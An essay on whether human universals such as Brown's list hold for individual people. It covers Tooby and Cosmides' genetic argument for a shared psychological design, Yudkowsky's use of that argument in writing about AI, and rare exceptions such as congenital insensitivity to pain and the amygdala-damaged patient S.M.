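# Do human universals hold for individual people?

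## What a human universal is, and whom it describes

A human universal is a trait of culture, society, language, behaviour or mind that observers have reported for all known peoples. Scholars have proposed hundreds of them, including grammar, cooking, marriage, gossip, envy and wariness around snakes. The best-known list comes from *Human Universals*, a 1991 book by Donald Brown, an anthropologist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. Some universals also describe each individual person, but many do not, because a trait can occur in every society even though most people in each society lack it. Finding music among all peoples, for example, does not by itself show that music is part of every person's make-up.

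### Brown's list

For much of the twentieth century, most American anthropologists held that culture determines how people behave, and they denied or played down whatever all cultures might have in common. Brown shared this view when he taught a seminar on primate and human sexuality with his colleague Donald Symons. Symons presented a list of sex differences that he believed held in every culture. Brown recalls on the website of The Human Journey that he immediately bet he could find a society in the ethnographic record (the accounts anthropologists write of peoples they have studied) with all of those traits reversed. The bet was lopsided, since a society that reversed only one or two of the differences would not have won it for him, but losing it shook his relativism.

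Meanwhile, field researchers were overturning some famous counterexamples to universals. Margaret Mead had described female dominance among the Tchambuli of New Guinea and an adolescence without stress in Samoa, and Benjamin Lee Whorf had claimed that the Hopi lacked a sense of time. In his retrospective essay *Human Universals (1991)*, Brown credits Deborah Gewertz, Derek Freeman and Ekkehart Malotki with refuting these claims between 1981 and 1983. So many others then began to publish on universals that Brown nearly dropped his own book. He returned to it when he thought of presenting the list as the ethnography of an imaginary tribe, the Universal People, and he considers that chapter probably the book's most effective part. In 2002 the psychologist Steven Pinker reprinted a slightly modified version of the list as an appendix to *The Blank Slate*, a best-selling defence of the idea of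 human nature. Most readers know the list from there or from copies online.

The appendix, *Donald E. Brown's List of Human Universals*, runs alphabetically from "abstraction in speech and thought" to "world view". According to its headnote, the list consists mainly of "surface" universals, meaning behaviour and overt language that ethnographers had noted. Brown left off deeper features of mental structure that only theory and experiment can reveal, traits that most but not all cultures show, and traits of the form "if a culture has A, it always has B". A supplement of items added since 1989 is less strictly limited to what ethnographers can observe. It includes observable items such as thumb sucking and toys, but also "mentalese", a hypothetical inner language of thought that no ethnographer could observe in the field. Brown writes that in a second edition he would rethink counting the Oedipus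 complex, Freud's theory of a child's desire for one parent and rivalry with the other, as a universal.

A trait can be on the list even if the people who have it have never noticed it. Anthropologists call a feature "emic" if a people's own culture represents it and "etic" if it is present whether or not anyone there has a concept of it. Brown (2004), in *Human universals, human nature & human culture*, gives the example of grammar, which every people has but only some have a concept of. Everyone also has a blood type, but few cultures sort people by it. Brown thinks emic universals are probably much rarer than etic ones.

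### Five kinds of universal

Brown defines universals as features that occur among all peoples known to ethnography and history, "so far as the record has been examined". He distinguishes five kinds, most of them adapted from linguistics, where the study of universals was already mature.

An absolute universal, such as body adornment, occurs among all known peoples. A near universal has a few known or suspected exceptions. Brown's examples are keeping dogs and making fire. There are good reports of a very few peoples who had no dogs, or who used fire without knowing how to make it. A conditional universal is an if-then rule. For example, if a culture prefers one hand for greetings or oaths, it prefers the right. Not every culture has such a preference, and Brown holds that the real universal in these cases is the rule or the mechanism underneath it.

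A statistical universal occurs in unrelated societies more often than chance would explain, though it may be far from occurring everywhere. For example, in a surprising number of unrelated languages, the word for the pupil of the eye also refers to a little person, apparently because people everywhere see a small reflection of themselves in other people's eyes. A universal pool is a limited set of options from which every society draws. A small number of contrasts in meaning, such as sex (brother and sister) and generation (father and son), accounts for the kinship vocabularies of all or nearly all societies, though each society uses its own selection.

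All five kinds of universal are defined by how widely a trait is spread across societies or languages. Even "statistical" here refers to a count of societies. So we can't tell from a trait's kind how many people in a given society have it.

### Four readings

Brown takes up that further question in a short passage. Many universals, he writes, have "a collective rather than individual referent": all societies have music and dance, but not all individuals dance or make music. Other universals occur in "all (normal) individuals", sometimes only in one sex or at certain ages. Past infancy, everyone gestures, classifies things, has likes and dislikes, and uses elementary logical concepts such as "not", "or" and "part/whole". (Whether anyone can define "normal" here without going in a circle is a question for later.)

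The division is useful but too coarse, as Brown's own examples show. Right after introducing the traits of all normal individuals, he mentions that women everywhere predominate in childcare and are on average younger than their mates. Many women have no children to care for, and some marry younger men, so these are facts about averages, which fit neither of his two headings. UW-Extension's *LSC Family and Diversity Issues Supplement* (2015) reproduces a finer table that separates traits of every member of an age or sex class (the startle reflex of newborns), traits of all populations (males being more physically aggressive on average), traits of some members of all populations (homicide, depression) and traits of all cultures (rules against incest).

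Four readings of the claim "trait T is universal" will serve from here on:

- Society-level universal: every known society has the trait, whichever of its members show it.
- Average universal: in every society studied, the average score shows the trait or effect.
- Majority universal: in every society studied, more than half of the people show the trait or effect.
- Person-level universal: every person shows the trait, apart from exceptions that are stated.

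Some of these kinds of universal imply others. A person-level universal is also a majority universal, as long as the stated exceptions never amount to half of a society. A majority universal is also a society-level universal, at least across the societies that researchers have studied, because a trait that most members show is one that some members show. The reverse inferences are not valid. The claim that every society has someone with a trait is far weaker than the claim that everyone in every society has it. For example, one drummer is enough to give a village of two hundred people music, so if every village has music, it follows only that each has at least one person who makes it.

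An average universal does not imply a majority universal, or the reverse. Suppose researchers measure an effect in ten people, and four score +5 while six score −1. The average is +1.4, so the group shows the effect, although six of its ten members show the opposite. If every society looked like this, the effect would be an average universal but a minority trait everywhere. With the signs reversed, six people in ten show the effect, but the average is negative. An average above zero in every society guarantees only that each society has at least one person above zero. If everyone scores above zero, the average must too, but if a claim allows exceptions, a few extreme ones can pull the average below zero.

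Some universals cannot be tested in individual people. "Males more aggressive", another entry on Brown's list, compares two groups, so no individual man can display it. Government and the division of labour are arrangements among people. Each person may live under a government, but that is a fact about where the person lives rather than a trait.

The table applies the four readings to ten entries from the list, taking each as a claim about what people visibly do.

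| Entry on Brown's list | Strongest reading the evidence supports | Grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Logical notion of "not" | Person-level, past infancy | Brown attributes it to everyone he counts as normal |
| Gestures | Person-level, past infancy | The same statement by Brown |
| Right-handedness as population norm | Majority | Most people in all societies are right-handed, according to Brown |
| Males more aggressive | Average | A comparison of two groups; UW-Extension has "on average" |
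| Husband older than wife on average | Average | The entry itself allows for couples who differ |
| Music | Society-level | Every society has it, but not everyone makes it |
| Mood- or consciousness-altering techniques | Society-level | Some members of all populations enter altered states |
| Murder proscribed | Society-level | A rule belongs to a culture, whoever breaks it or disagrees with it |
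| Snakes, wariness around | Society-level | Ethnographers reported it of peoples; the list gives no counts of persons |
| Dance | None of the four | One well-studied people does not dance |

The evidence for the top two entries is weaker than their position suggests. Brown asserts that everyone past infancy gestures and uses "not", which is plausible, but he cites no survey of individuals. The entry on snakes might deserve a higher place. Brown classes it as a trait of the mind, and if fear of snakes is part of an evolved design that people share, most individuals should have at least a predisposition to it. The list cannot settle whether they do, because Brown compiled it from descriptions of whole peoples.

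### Capacity and expression

A person can have the psychological machinery for a trait without showing the trait in behaviour. Below, *capacity* means having the machinery, and *expression* means showing the trait. Brown compares such traits to calluses, which not everyone has but which form where a hand is exposed to steady friction. Manvir Singh, an anthropologist at the University of California, Davis, draws nearly the same distinction in his 2025 review of cultural universals for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. He separates psychological universals from behavioural ones and warns that the first do not necessarily produce the second.

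The clearest case is the Northern Aché, an Indigenous people of Paraguay. Kim Hill, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, spent 122 months among them between 1977 and 2020 and never saw them dance or heard anyone sing to an infant. Singh and Hill published the finding in 2025, and Neuroscience News' *Dance and Lullabies May Not Be Human Universals After All* reprints their abstract. Apart from church singing, which missionaries introduced, Northern Aché adults sing alone and in very few styles. Men sing mostly about hunting and women mostly about dead relatives, and children sometimes imitate the adults' songs. Aché babies are as fussy as any others. Their parents calm them with playful speech, funny faces, smiling and giggling, according to ASU News' *New research suggests lullabies and dancing are not universal* (2025).

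The Northern Aché appear to have lost dance and lullabies. Singh and Hill argue that the group's ancestors dropped both practices when their numbers fell too low to pass on a complex culture. Shamanism, horticulture and fire-making seem to have been lost the same way; in Hill's time, people kept sticks burning because nobody could start a new fire. Nautilus also reports genetic evidence that the Northern Aché may be related to earlier farming communities whose other descendants do have dance and lullabies. The Southern Aché play flutes and dance together. The practices may instead have disappeared later, while the Northern Aché were settling on reservations, when they also gave up puberty ceremonies and hunting magic. On either account, a whole people stopped doing something that music theorists had treated as close to instinct.

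Dance is therefore not a society-level universal of expression, and neither are lullabies, which Singh now classes as near universals. Singh and Hill nevertheless call their observations "consistent with a universal psychological capacity" for both. If the relatives of the Northern Aché dance, it is more likely that the Northern Aché lost the tradition over a few generations than that they lack the psychology for it. But observations that are merely consistent with a capacity are weak evidence for it. Singh reasons that Aché parents would presumably find lullabies useful because lullabies soothe infants elsewhere, which is an inference from other populations and not a test on this one. Because missing behaviour, even in an entire people, cannot refute a claim about capacity, such a claim needs evidence of its own, such as how readily people who grew up without a practice take to it.

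Geneticists date the earliest known split between human populations, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else, to about 135,000 years ago. *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* argues that if full musicality had evolved after that split, some living populations should lack it, and none is known that does. The Northern Aché are consistent with this argument because they sing, though they fit less well with the paper's claim that synchronised group dance is among the building blocks musical cultures share. The argument concerns whole populations, so it allows for some people in every generation being born without the capacity.

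A behavior can also be universal without reflecting any specific feature of the mind. Brown traces most universals to one of three causes: the spread of old and useful inventions, the way cultures reflect physical facts, and the workings of the evolved mind. Cooking and the use of fire seem to belong to the first group, since early humans had them and took them wherever they went. A person who never learns to cook need not lack any mental capacity, and the universality of cooking is poor evidence of an innate disposition to cook.

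### Grading universals by comparing cultures

In psychology, *Psychological Universals* (Norenzayan and Heine, 2005) ranks mental processes on a four-level scale by how alike they are across cultures. At the top, an accessibility universal exists in every culture, and people everywhere use it for the same purpose and equally readily. A functional universal exists everywhere and serves the same purpose, but people use it more readily in some cultures than in others. An existential universal exists everywhere in principle, but people in different cultures use it for different purposes. A nonuniversal, such as doing sums on an imagined abacus, is missing from some cultures.

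The top grade, accessibility universal, is so demanding that even susceptibility to the well-known Müller-Lyer illusion does not meet it. In this illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrow-like fins at their ends. In the 1960s Marshall Segall and his colleagues measured its strength in a range of societies by lengthening one line until each viewer judged the two to be equal. *The Weirdest People in the World* (Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan, 2009) compares the results from 16 of those societies. American undergraduates needed the shorter-looking line to be about a fifth longer than the other. For San foragers of the Kalahari, the required difference was indistinguishable from zero. Segall's team suspected that growing up among the square corners of modern buildings makes people susceptible to the illusion.

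An accessibility universal, the strongest kind in Norenzayan and Heine's scheme, can be absent in many individuals. They define psychological universals as core mental attributes that humans everywhere share, which sounds like a claim about individuals, but their grades depend on comparisons between cultures, and researchers usually compare averages. An effect with the same average strength in every culture would pass every comparison and earn the top grade even if a third of the people in each culture did not show it.

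### How good the evidence is

Brown writes that "no one can really know the conditions in all societies", so every claim of universality depends on a sample, and "in most cases this sampling has not been rigorous." Different observers wrote the original reports, sometimes many years apart and often without much precision. He concludes that some claims deserve much more confidence than others. Still, he thinks even two societies can be highly suggestive if they are different enough, and he points to film from the 1930s of Australian prospectors meeting New Guinea highlanders who had never seen outsiders. The two groups could hardly have borrowed their similarities from each other. This is a fair argument about where a similarity comes from, but it does little to rule out a third society that lacks the trait.

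Anthropologists have tried to do better by assembling standard samples, such as the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of 186 societies and the Probability Sample File of 60. According to Singh's review, samples small enough to work with still leave out much of human diversity, the societies in them are not fully independent of one another, and nearly all of them are living or recently studied. If researchers find a trait in all of 60 societies drawn at random and independently, they can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 5 per cent of societies lack it. With 186 societies, the figure falls to about 1.6 per cent. Because real samples are neither random nor independent, the true uncertainty is greater.

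The Northern Aché show how an exception to a universal can go unreported. Singh had worked on cross-cultural research that supported the universality of dance and infant-directed song. Hill, who had lived among the Northern Aché, contacted him to say that they seemed to be an exception. Singh recalls that Hill had been unsure how to report something he had not seen. An ethnographer can record a dance on the first evening, but it takes years to establish that a people never dances, and few fieldworkers set out to publish that a behavior is absent.

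Researchers have found evidence against other claimed universals besides the lullaby. A large team tested speakers of 20 languages and found no single ranking of how well people communicate about each sense, though Western writers since Aristotle had assumed that people everywhere do best with sight and hearing and worst with smell. Linguists have gathered evidence against several supposed universals of language, including personal pronouns, which are on Brown's list. Personality among the Tsimane, forager-farmers in Bolivia, varies along two dimensions rather than the five in psychologists' standard model, which holds up in wealthy industrial countries. Singh still reports that cognitive scientists broadly agree that the foundations of human psychology are the same everywhere, but it is hard to know which traits belong to those foundations.

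Experimental psychologists measure individuals, but they draw most of them from a small part of the world's population. Henrich and colleagues cite an analysis of leading journals in six branches of psychology from 2003 to 2007, in which 68 per cent of subjects came from the United States and 96 per cent from Western industrialised countries, home to 12 per cent of the world's population. In the foremost journal of social psychology, two thirds of the American samples consisted solely of undergraduates taking psychology courses. Henrich and colleagues call such subjects WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and find that these subjects are at the extreme of the human range on many measures. The researchers expect that a full count of similarities among peoples would be large, and cite Brown's book in support, but doubt that anyone can yet use such samples to tell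 the reliably developing features of the mind from the local ones.

They also leave dancing, fire-making, cooking, kinship, play, trade and grammar out of their review. They explain that such society-level universals, taken at face value, imply nothing specific about the underlying psychology, and that researchers have rarely measured them systematically in individual people.

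## The evolutionary argument that all people share one psychological design

Researchers have rarely checked the entries on Brown's list person by person, but evolutionary psychologists have an argument that would make much of this checking unnecessary. They hold that, because of how genes pass from parents to children, one person will very rarely have a complex mental mechanism that another lacks. If they are right, and a trait depends on such a mechanism, then practically everyone has that mechanism.

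John Tooby, an anthropologist, and Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, gave the argument its fullest form. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* traces their school to around 1990, when they joined Donald Symons at the University of California. Symons was the colleague whose list of sex differences had provoked Brown's bet. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) begin *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* by noting that virtually everyone has one stomach, two lungs and a pancreas, arranged in the same way, even though each person carries a unique combination of genes. They set out to explain how such varied genes produce such a uniform body, and why the mind should be equally uniform.

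### The argument step by step

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A complex adaptation has many parts that work only together, and building it takes many genes.
2. Sexual reproduction breaks up combinations of genes in every generation.
3. So if people differed in which of the necessary genes they carried, hardly anyone would have the full set, and natural selection could neither build the adaptation nor keep it.
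4. The mind, like the body, consists largely of complex adaptations.
5. Therefore all people of the same sex and age have nearly the same mental machinery, and inherited differences between them are mostly differences of degree.

Tooby and Cosmides define an adaptation as a feature that became established because it helped the individuals who had it, or their relatives, to reproduce. They compare a complex adaptation to a car engine. The colour of the radiator hose makes no difference to the engine, and a slightly better or worse part changes its performance a little. A radically different part stops it, unless an engineer redesigns the neighbouring parts at the same time. Random mutation almost never produces such matching changes. A complex adaptation also involves many genes. The human female reproductive system, for example, requires thousands to act together.

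Suppose an adaptation needs ten gene variants, and half of the population carries each one, independently of the others. The chance that a given person carries all ten is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. In general, if a share *p* of people carries each of *n* independent variants, the share with the full set is *pⁿ*. Reshuffling also makes it hard for a parent who has all ten to pass them on. If that parent has one copy of each variant and the other parent has none, each child has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten, provided the genes are not close together on a chromosome.

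| Share of people carrying each variant | Share with all 10 | Share with all 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | About 1 in 10³⁰ |
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People have two copies of most genes. If half the copies of each gene in the population are the right variant and one copy is enough, three quarters of people carry each variant and 5.6 per cent carry all ten. If a person needs two copies of each variant, fewer than one in a million people have them all. Either way, an adaptation that needs a hundred genes can work reliably only if almost everyone carries almost all of the right variants.

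Some species do contain very different designs, such as queen and worker ants, or males and females. Tooby and Cosmides explain these without giving up the premises. Every individual carries nearly all the genes for both designs, and a switch activates one set or the other. The switch for sex is a gene on the Y chromosome in humans and the temperature at which the egg develops in alligators.

Tooby and Cosmides explain the large genetic variation between people as a defence against disease. Germs evolve quickly to exploit the body chemistry of their hosts, so parents benefit from having children whose chemistry differs from their own. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. Termites that eat the wooden house cannot eat the other two, but a visitor would find the kitchen in the same place in all three. Similarly, genetic variation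 can protect people from germs without changing how their organs work. As a side effect, it would give people slightly different tastes, talents and tempers.

Twin studies, including the studies of moral traits discussed later, can show why people differ but not what mental machinery they share. They measure heritability, which is the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences between people. Having two legs has a heritability of about zero, although genes specify legs, because almost everyone is born with two. If everyone had the same mental machinery, its heritability would also be zero.

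### How far the premises hold

As the table shows, nearly everyone can have a working version of each gene while most people lack a complete working set. If each of a hundred genes works in 99 per cent of people, only 37 per cent of people have a flawless set. The figure is the same for a thousand genes that each work in 99.9 per cent of people. Tooby and Cosmides accept that everyone carries some harmful variants. They compare the result to brains that started out identical and then each received 10,000 microscopic injuries and a few larger ones, all at random. Since most people can see, speak and recognise their friends, most harmful variants must impair mental abilities slightly rather than eliminate them.

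Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller built on this idea in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality* (2007). They proposed that people differ in general intelligence largely because they carry different loads of mildly harmful mutations, which keep arising as selection removes older ones. That fits the conclusion that inherited differences are differences of degree. But a mechanism can be so weak in some people that for practical purposes they lack it. The argument's premises don't determine how many such people there are.

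Penke and his colleagues explained personality differently, by balancing selection, which maintains alternative variants in a population. A common form is negative frequency-dependent selection, in which a variant does better the rarer it is. For example, if a moth comes in brown and green and birds learn to look for the more common colour, the rarer one survives better until it becomes common, and both persist. Hunt and Jaeggi (2022), in *Specialised minds*, mention isopods, sunfish, garter snakes and shorebirds in which some males imitate females to mate. Human trustworthiness might vary for a similar reason. *Evolution of trust and trustworthiness* models a population whose members can give up some benefit to find out how cooperative others are. This monitoring can maintain both more and less trustworthy types, and the differences between them make monitoring worthwhile for some members.

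David Sloan Wilson, an evolutionary biologist, argued in *Adaptive genetic variation and human evolutionary psychology* (1994) that natural selection can produce useful genetic differences as well as flexible responses to circumstances, and that Tooby and Cosmides had been too quick to play down such differences in humans. They had discussed the possibility and set a demanding standard for it. To show that extraverts and introverts are two evolved types, for example, a researcher would need to find a set of traits that vary together, show that the combination makes adaptive sense, and show that each type gains from being rare. The predicted proportions of extraverts and introverts would also have to match the actual ones. In 1990 Tooby and Cosmides knew of no personality trait that had met the standard.

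Del Giudice (2025), in *Are heritable individual differences just genetic noise*, reports that most measurable traits depend on a very large number of genetic variants, and that those with large effects tend to be rarer and younger than the rest. Selection leaves this pattern when it keeps removing harmful variants. Direct tests for balancing selection have mostly found no evidence of it. Del Giudice thinks some scholars go too far when they infer from these findings that heritable differences are useless or harmful. The tests are much less informative than many people believe, and the same pattern could arise even if some of the differences are useful.

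For this argument, the number of genetic variants behind a trait matters more than their purpose. Chabris and colleagues, in *Why Is It Hard to Find Genes …*, argue that behavioural traits may depend on hundreds or thousands of variants, each with a tiny effect. That looks more like many small adjustments to one design than like several different designs. So even if selection preserves some personality differences, the reshuffling argument still limits the form they can take.

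The evolutionary argument does not limit differences between people to small adjustments, however. The philosopher David Buller, in *Adapting Minds* (2005), objected that a single genetic switch can send development down either of two paths, as it does with the sexes. Two people could then differ in complex mental mechanisms while sharing nearly all their genes. He also doubted the analogy between minds and anatomy. Bodies look uniform if one counts organs but not if one compares blood types, and minds might likewise be uniform only in broad outline.

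Tooby and Cosmides can reply that the genes for both designs would still be universal. They expect genetic switches to be rare in psychology anyway, because responding to circumstances is usually better than being committed to one design at conception. This reply defends their thesis about "potential functional architecture". But shared genes do not guarantee shared machinery when development can take more than one path. A man, for example, carries nearly all the genes for a uterus but does not have one. Shared genes therefore do not guarantee a capacity in the sense used here, and the argument supports a person-level universal of capacity only for machinery that has a single developmental path.

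Reshuffling has exceptions too. Sometimes a stretch of chromosome is flipped, and its genes then pass to offspring as a block, called a supergene. In the ruff, a wading bird, a block of roughly a hundred genes produces males that differ from ordinary males in plumage, size and courtship, and some of them look like females. Tooby and Cosmides wrote that nobody had seen so many functional genes linked in this way in humans. The ruff shows that evolution can link that many, but nobody has found a block of human genes that produces a distinct type of mind.

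The fourth premise needs the most work, and it has to be checked separately for each trait. The argument applies only if a trait on Brown's list is a complex adaptation, which the argument itself cannot show. Language is a good candidate, but cooking is a poor one because it is an old and useful invention. For a moral rule such as the ban on murder, one would first have to find the mechanisms behind the rule and show that selection shaped them for some function.

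### One design, many outcomes

Even where the argument succeeds, it establishes much less about how people behave than about which psychological mechanisms they have. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a hypothetical mechanism for detecting and responding to a partner's infidelity. They think a person is about as likely to lack it as to lack a pancreas or a spleen, but someone who has never encountered the cues that activate it may never have felt jealous. On their account, everyone also has a mechanism for fearing snakes, but some people need stronger or clearer signs of danger to activate it, so one person develops a phobia while another with the same experiences does not.

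Wariness of snakes would then be a capacity that every person has, which is a stronger claim than Brown's list alone could justify. But a person who calmly handles snakes would no longer count as an exception, because a researcher could always say that this person has the mechanism with a high threshold. To keep the claim testable, researchers would have to show that such people learn to fear snakes more readily than, say, flowers.

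The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science defines a reaction norm as the range of traits a single genotype can produce across different environments. Biologists can draw it as a line on a graph, with the environment on the horizontal axis and the trait on the vertical axis. In the simplest case the line is straight, *y* = *a* + *bE*, where *y* is the trait, *E* measures the environment, *a* is the trait's value when *E* is zero, and *b* is how strongly the person responds to the environment.

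Suppose a person's readiness to become aggressive is *y* = *a* + *bE*, where *E* is how much violence surrounds them. Two people with *a* = 1 and *b* = 2 share a reaction norm, but if one lives at *E* = 1 and the other at *E* = 4, they score 3 and 9. Two people who both live at *E* = 4 would also score 3 and 9 if the first had a weaker response, *b* = 0.5. The scores alone don't show whether two people differ in their surroundings or in how they respond to them. Both kinds of difference are real, and *Heterogeneous responsiveness to environmental stimuli* describes individual differences in responsiveness as well documented. Everyone in the example has the same machinery in the sense that their aggression depends on surrounding violence by the same kind of rule.

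Brown offers five ways to reconcile a single design with varied behaviour, some of which involve reaction norms. A mechanism may adjust to local conditions. For instance, people seem to judge attractiveness partly against the average of the faces they have seen, so standards of beauty shift with the faces around them. The genes that build the brain also interact with varying environments, and modern environments differ greatly from those in which humans evolved. Brown compares some modern behaviour, such as overeating where processed food is plentiful, to the strange habits of animals in zoos.

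The other three concern how people use mechanisms they already have. Many mechanisms set a goal, such as finding food or a mate, but leave open a huge number of ways to reach it. Mechanisms can also conflict, as when people who are fasting ignore their hunger to keep other people's approval. A mechanism can also have side effects unrelated to its original function. The outer ear evolved to gather sound, but it also holds up glasses. Brown draws on work by the anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld to suggest that racial thinking uses a mechanism that evolved for sorting people into kinds, such as kin, sexes and occupations.

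Brown was mainly explaining why cultures differ, but the same processes can also make neighbours or siblings differ. Tooby and Cosmides imagine a mental rule to use aggression whenever it is likely to benefit the person. If everyone followed this rule, large, strong people would be aggressive more often than small, weak ones. Aggressiveness would be heritable because size and strength are, even though everyone had the same rule. Upbringing could add to these differences. Tooby and Cosmides suggest that violent treatment in childhood prepares a person for a violent world, which might explain why abused children are more often aggressive as adults.

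Two adults with the same psychological mechanisms could sincerely disagree about whether violence is an acceptable way to settle a dispute, and each might find the other's view hard to understand. If the argument succeeds, it shows that they share these mechanisms, but not that any particular value is a majority universal, let alone a person-level one.

### Whether a species has a nature

Tooby and Cosmides call this set of mechanisms human nature. In an older sense, the phrase means an essence that makes a creature human, but their argument does not require such an essence. In *On Human Nature* (1986), the philosopher David Hull denied that one exists. In his view, a species is a lineage, and an organism belongs to it by descent. A tiger cub born without stripes is still a tiger. All members of a species may at times share a trait that no other creatures have, but Hull regarded such cases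 as temporary and fairly rare accidents of evolution. He saw variation as normal in a species, not as a departure from its true form.

Hull's view allows that every living person may happen to share a trait. Having two lungs, for example, can be nearly universal in humans without being unique to them or defining them. But if species membership depends on descent, as Hull holds, a person who lacks jealousy or empathy is still fully human, and so still counts as a counterexample to the claim that everyone has these traits.

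In *A Plea for Human Nature* (2008), Edouard Machery agreed with Hull about essences but used "human nature" in a weaker sense, to mean the properties that humans tend to have as a result of the evolution of their species. Walking on two legs is part of human nature in this sense, even though some people cannot walk. Machery's definition excludes the belief that water is wet, which nearly everyone holds, because it comes from experience rather than evolution.

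Machery's concept of human nature is close to a majority universal with an evolutionary cause, except that he counts across all humans rather than within each society. A trait could therefore belong to human nature even if most members of one small society lacked it. If a trait is part of human nature in this sense, a stranger probably has it. Tooby and Cosmides make a stronger claim, but only about complex machinery, while Machery's account also covers simple evolved traits that happen to be common.

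### The argument in writing about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence, brought the argument to readers interested in AI. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) calculates that if an adaptation needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10 per cent, the chance of assembling all six is one in a million. He also argues that if gene B works only in the presence of gene A, selection will not favour B much until A is nearly universal. Once B and other genes depend on A, a change to A would stop them working, so A becomes hard to replace. He infers that Einstein's brain and a village idiot's had almost the same design.

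He was interested in how people imagine other minds. Humans have only dealt closely with minds that share their own design, so they take its features for granted. He complains that scriptwriters invent AIs that are cool and unemotional until stress makes them angry, and that these AIs then show the standard human facial expression for anger.

Yudkowsky states the conclusion more strongly than Tooby and Cosmides do. He writes that in a sexually reproducing species "complex adaptations are necessarily universal", allowing only sex differences as an exception. Tooby and Cosmides also allow for other genetic switches and for frequency-dependent types, and commenters on Yudkowsky's essay raised frequency-dependent types as an objection.

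One commenter also disputed the order of events, since gene B can spread when only a fifth of the population has gene A. Suppose B raises reproduction by 5 per cent in people with A and does nothing in the rest. B's average advantage is then 1 per cent, which is enough for selection to act on in a large population. As B spreads, A becomes more useful too, so both genes still tend to become universal. But at a steady advantage of 1 per cent, a gene takes about 900 generations, or more than 20,000 years, to go from 1 per cent of a population to 99 per cent, so some adaptations may not be universal yet.

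Simpler changes can spread without a whole set of genes already in place. Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, answered Yudkowsky with an argument from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending concede that humans have probably not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since they began leaving their ancestral environment some 50,000 years ago, but they hold that minor adaptations can spread quickly and have powerful effects. Tooby and Cosmides had already given a physical example, the ability of adults in milk-drinking populations to digest lactose. This example does not settle whether similar changes have altered minds.

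Yudkowsky's use of Brown's list is weaker than his genetic argument. He treats the list as a catalogue of psychological properties, and he takes the worldwide recurrence of storytelling, marriage rituals and jealousy as support for a common brain design. But many entries are universal only at the level of societies. He also cites six emotions that people in every known culture supposedly show with the same facial expressions. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reports that researchers increasingly dispute the theory of universal basic emotions behind this claim.

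The first commenter guessed that Yudkowsky was preparing a theory of morality for all humans, which Yudkowsky denied. The commenter thought such a theory would fail because whatever everyone shares is irrelevant to a moral disagreement, since no human could hold a moral stance that was really contrary to human nature. But people who share a concern can still misjudge the facts. Two people may both care about suffering and disagree about fishing because one of them believes that fish feel no pain. Because they share that concern, learning more about fish could settle their dispute. It could not settle a dispute between people who agree about the pain but give it different weight. Proposals to base an AI's values on a shared human design therefore depend on how many moral disagreements come from such differences in weight.

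## The people left out by the phrase "all normal individuals"

The evolutionary argument predicts that very few people lack any given piece of complex mental machinery, but not that nobody does. Writers on universals, including Brown, usually exclude those few people with the word "normal". In a passage that UW-Extension reprints, the anthropologist Melvin Konner defines one kind of universal as behaviour that "all normal members" of every known society show, such as walking on two legs or smiling in greeting.

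The word "normal" can make a claim empty. Suppose a man claims that all normal people feel pain, then meets a woman who has never felt any. He replies that she is not normal. If his only reason is that she feels no pain, his claim amounts to "everyone who feels pain feels pain", and no discovery could count against it. He needs a test of normality that doesn't depend on whether she feels pain.

### Known exceptions

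People with congenital insensitivity to pain can feel touch but not pain. Affected children bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and break bones repeatedly, and some die of injuries or illnesses that nobody detected in time. *Identification of founder and novel mutations that cause congenital insensitivity to pain* describes two main types. Faults in the gene NTRK1 kill the pain-sensing nerve cells or stop them from developing. With faults in SCN9A, the cells exist but cannot send their signal. Cells in the nose need the same gene, so these people usually cannot smell either. In both types, the capacity to feel pain is missing. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* contrasts this with indifference to pain, in which the signal arrives by the usual route but does not trouble the person.

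Nobody has a reliable count of these people. For the type in which patients also cannot sweat, *A novel NTRK1 splice site variant causing congenital insensitivity to pain* gives a prevalence of 1 in 125 million, and of 1 in 600,000 to 950,000 in Japan. The two figures cannot both be right, since the first implies about 65 patients in the world and the second at least 130 in Japan. *Investigation of a Novel NTRK1 Variation Causing Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* calls the prevalence unknown. Doctors learn of these patients from case reports and genetic tests, not from surveys of whole populations, so the estimates depend partly on how thoroughly anyone has looked for cases.

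**Fear.** An American woman known as S.M. has a rare genetic condition, Urbach–Wiethe disease, that destroyed her amygdalae, two small brain structures that help people detect and learn from threats. Justin Feinstein and his colleagues took her to a haunted house and an exotic pet shop and showed her frightening films, but never saw her afraid. She had told them for years that she hated snakes, but in the shop she held one and asked to touch the more dangerous ones.

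In 2013 the same group had S.M. and two other women with similar damage inhale air containing 35 per cent carbon dioxide. All three panicked, compared with three of twelve people with intact brains. Carbon dioxide makes the blood more acidic, and the brain can detect this directly, so the panic probably starts without the amygdala. *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala may help restrain panic. Healthy people's responses also vary. *Understanding rat emotional responses to CO2* cites an experiment in which only half of healthy participants reported more fear or anxiety after two breaths of the gas.

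S.M. can therefore panic but seems unable to fear things she sees and hears. Her case is consistent with the claim that everyone can feel fear, but it contradicts the claim that everyone has a working mechanism for fearing snakes. Doctors have described only a few hundred people with her disease, not all of whom have lost both amygdalae, and there is no useful estimate of how many people are like her.

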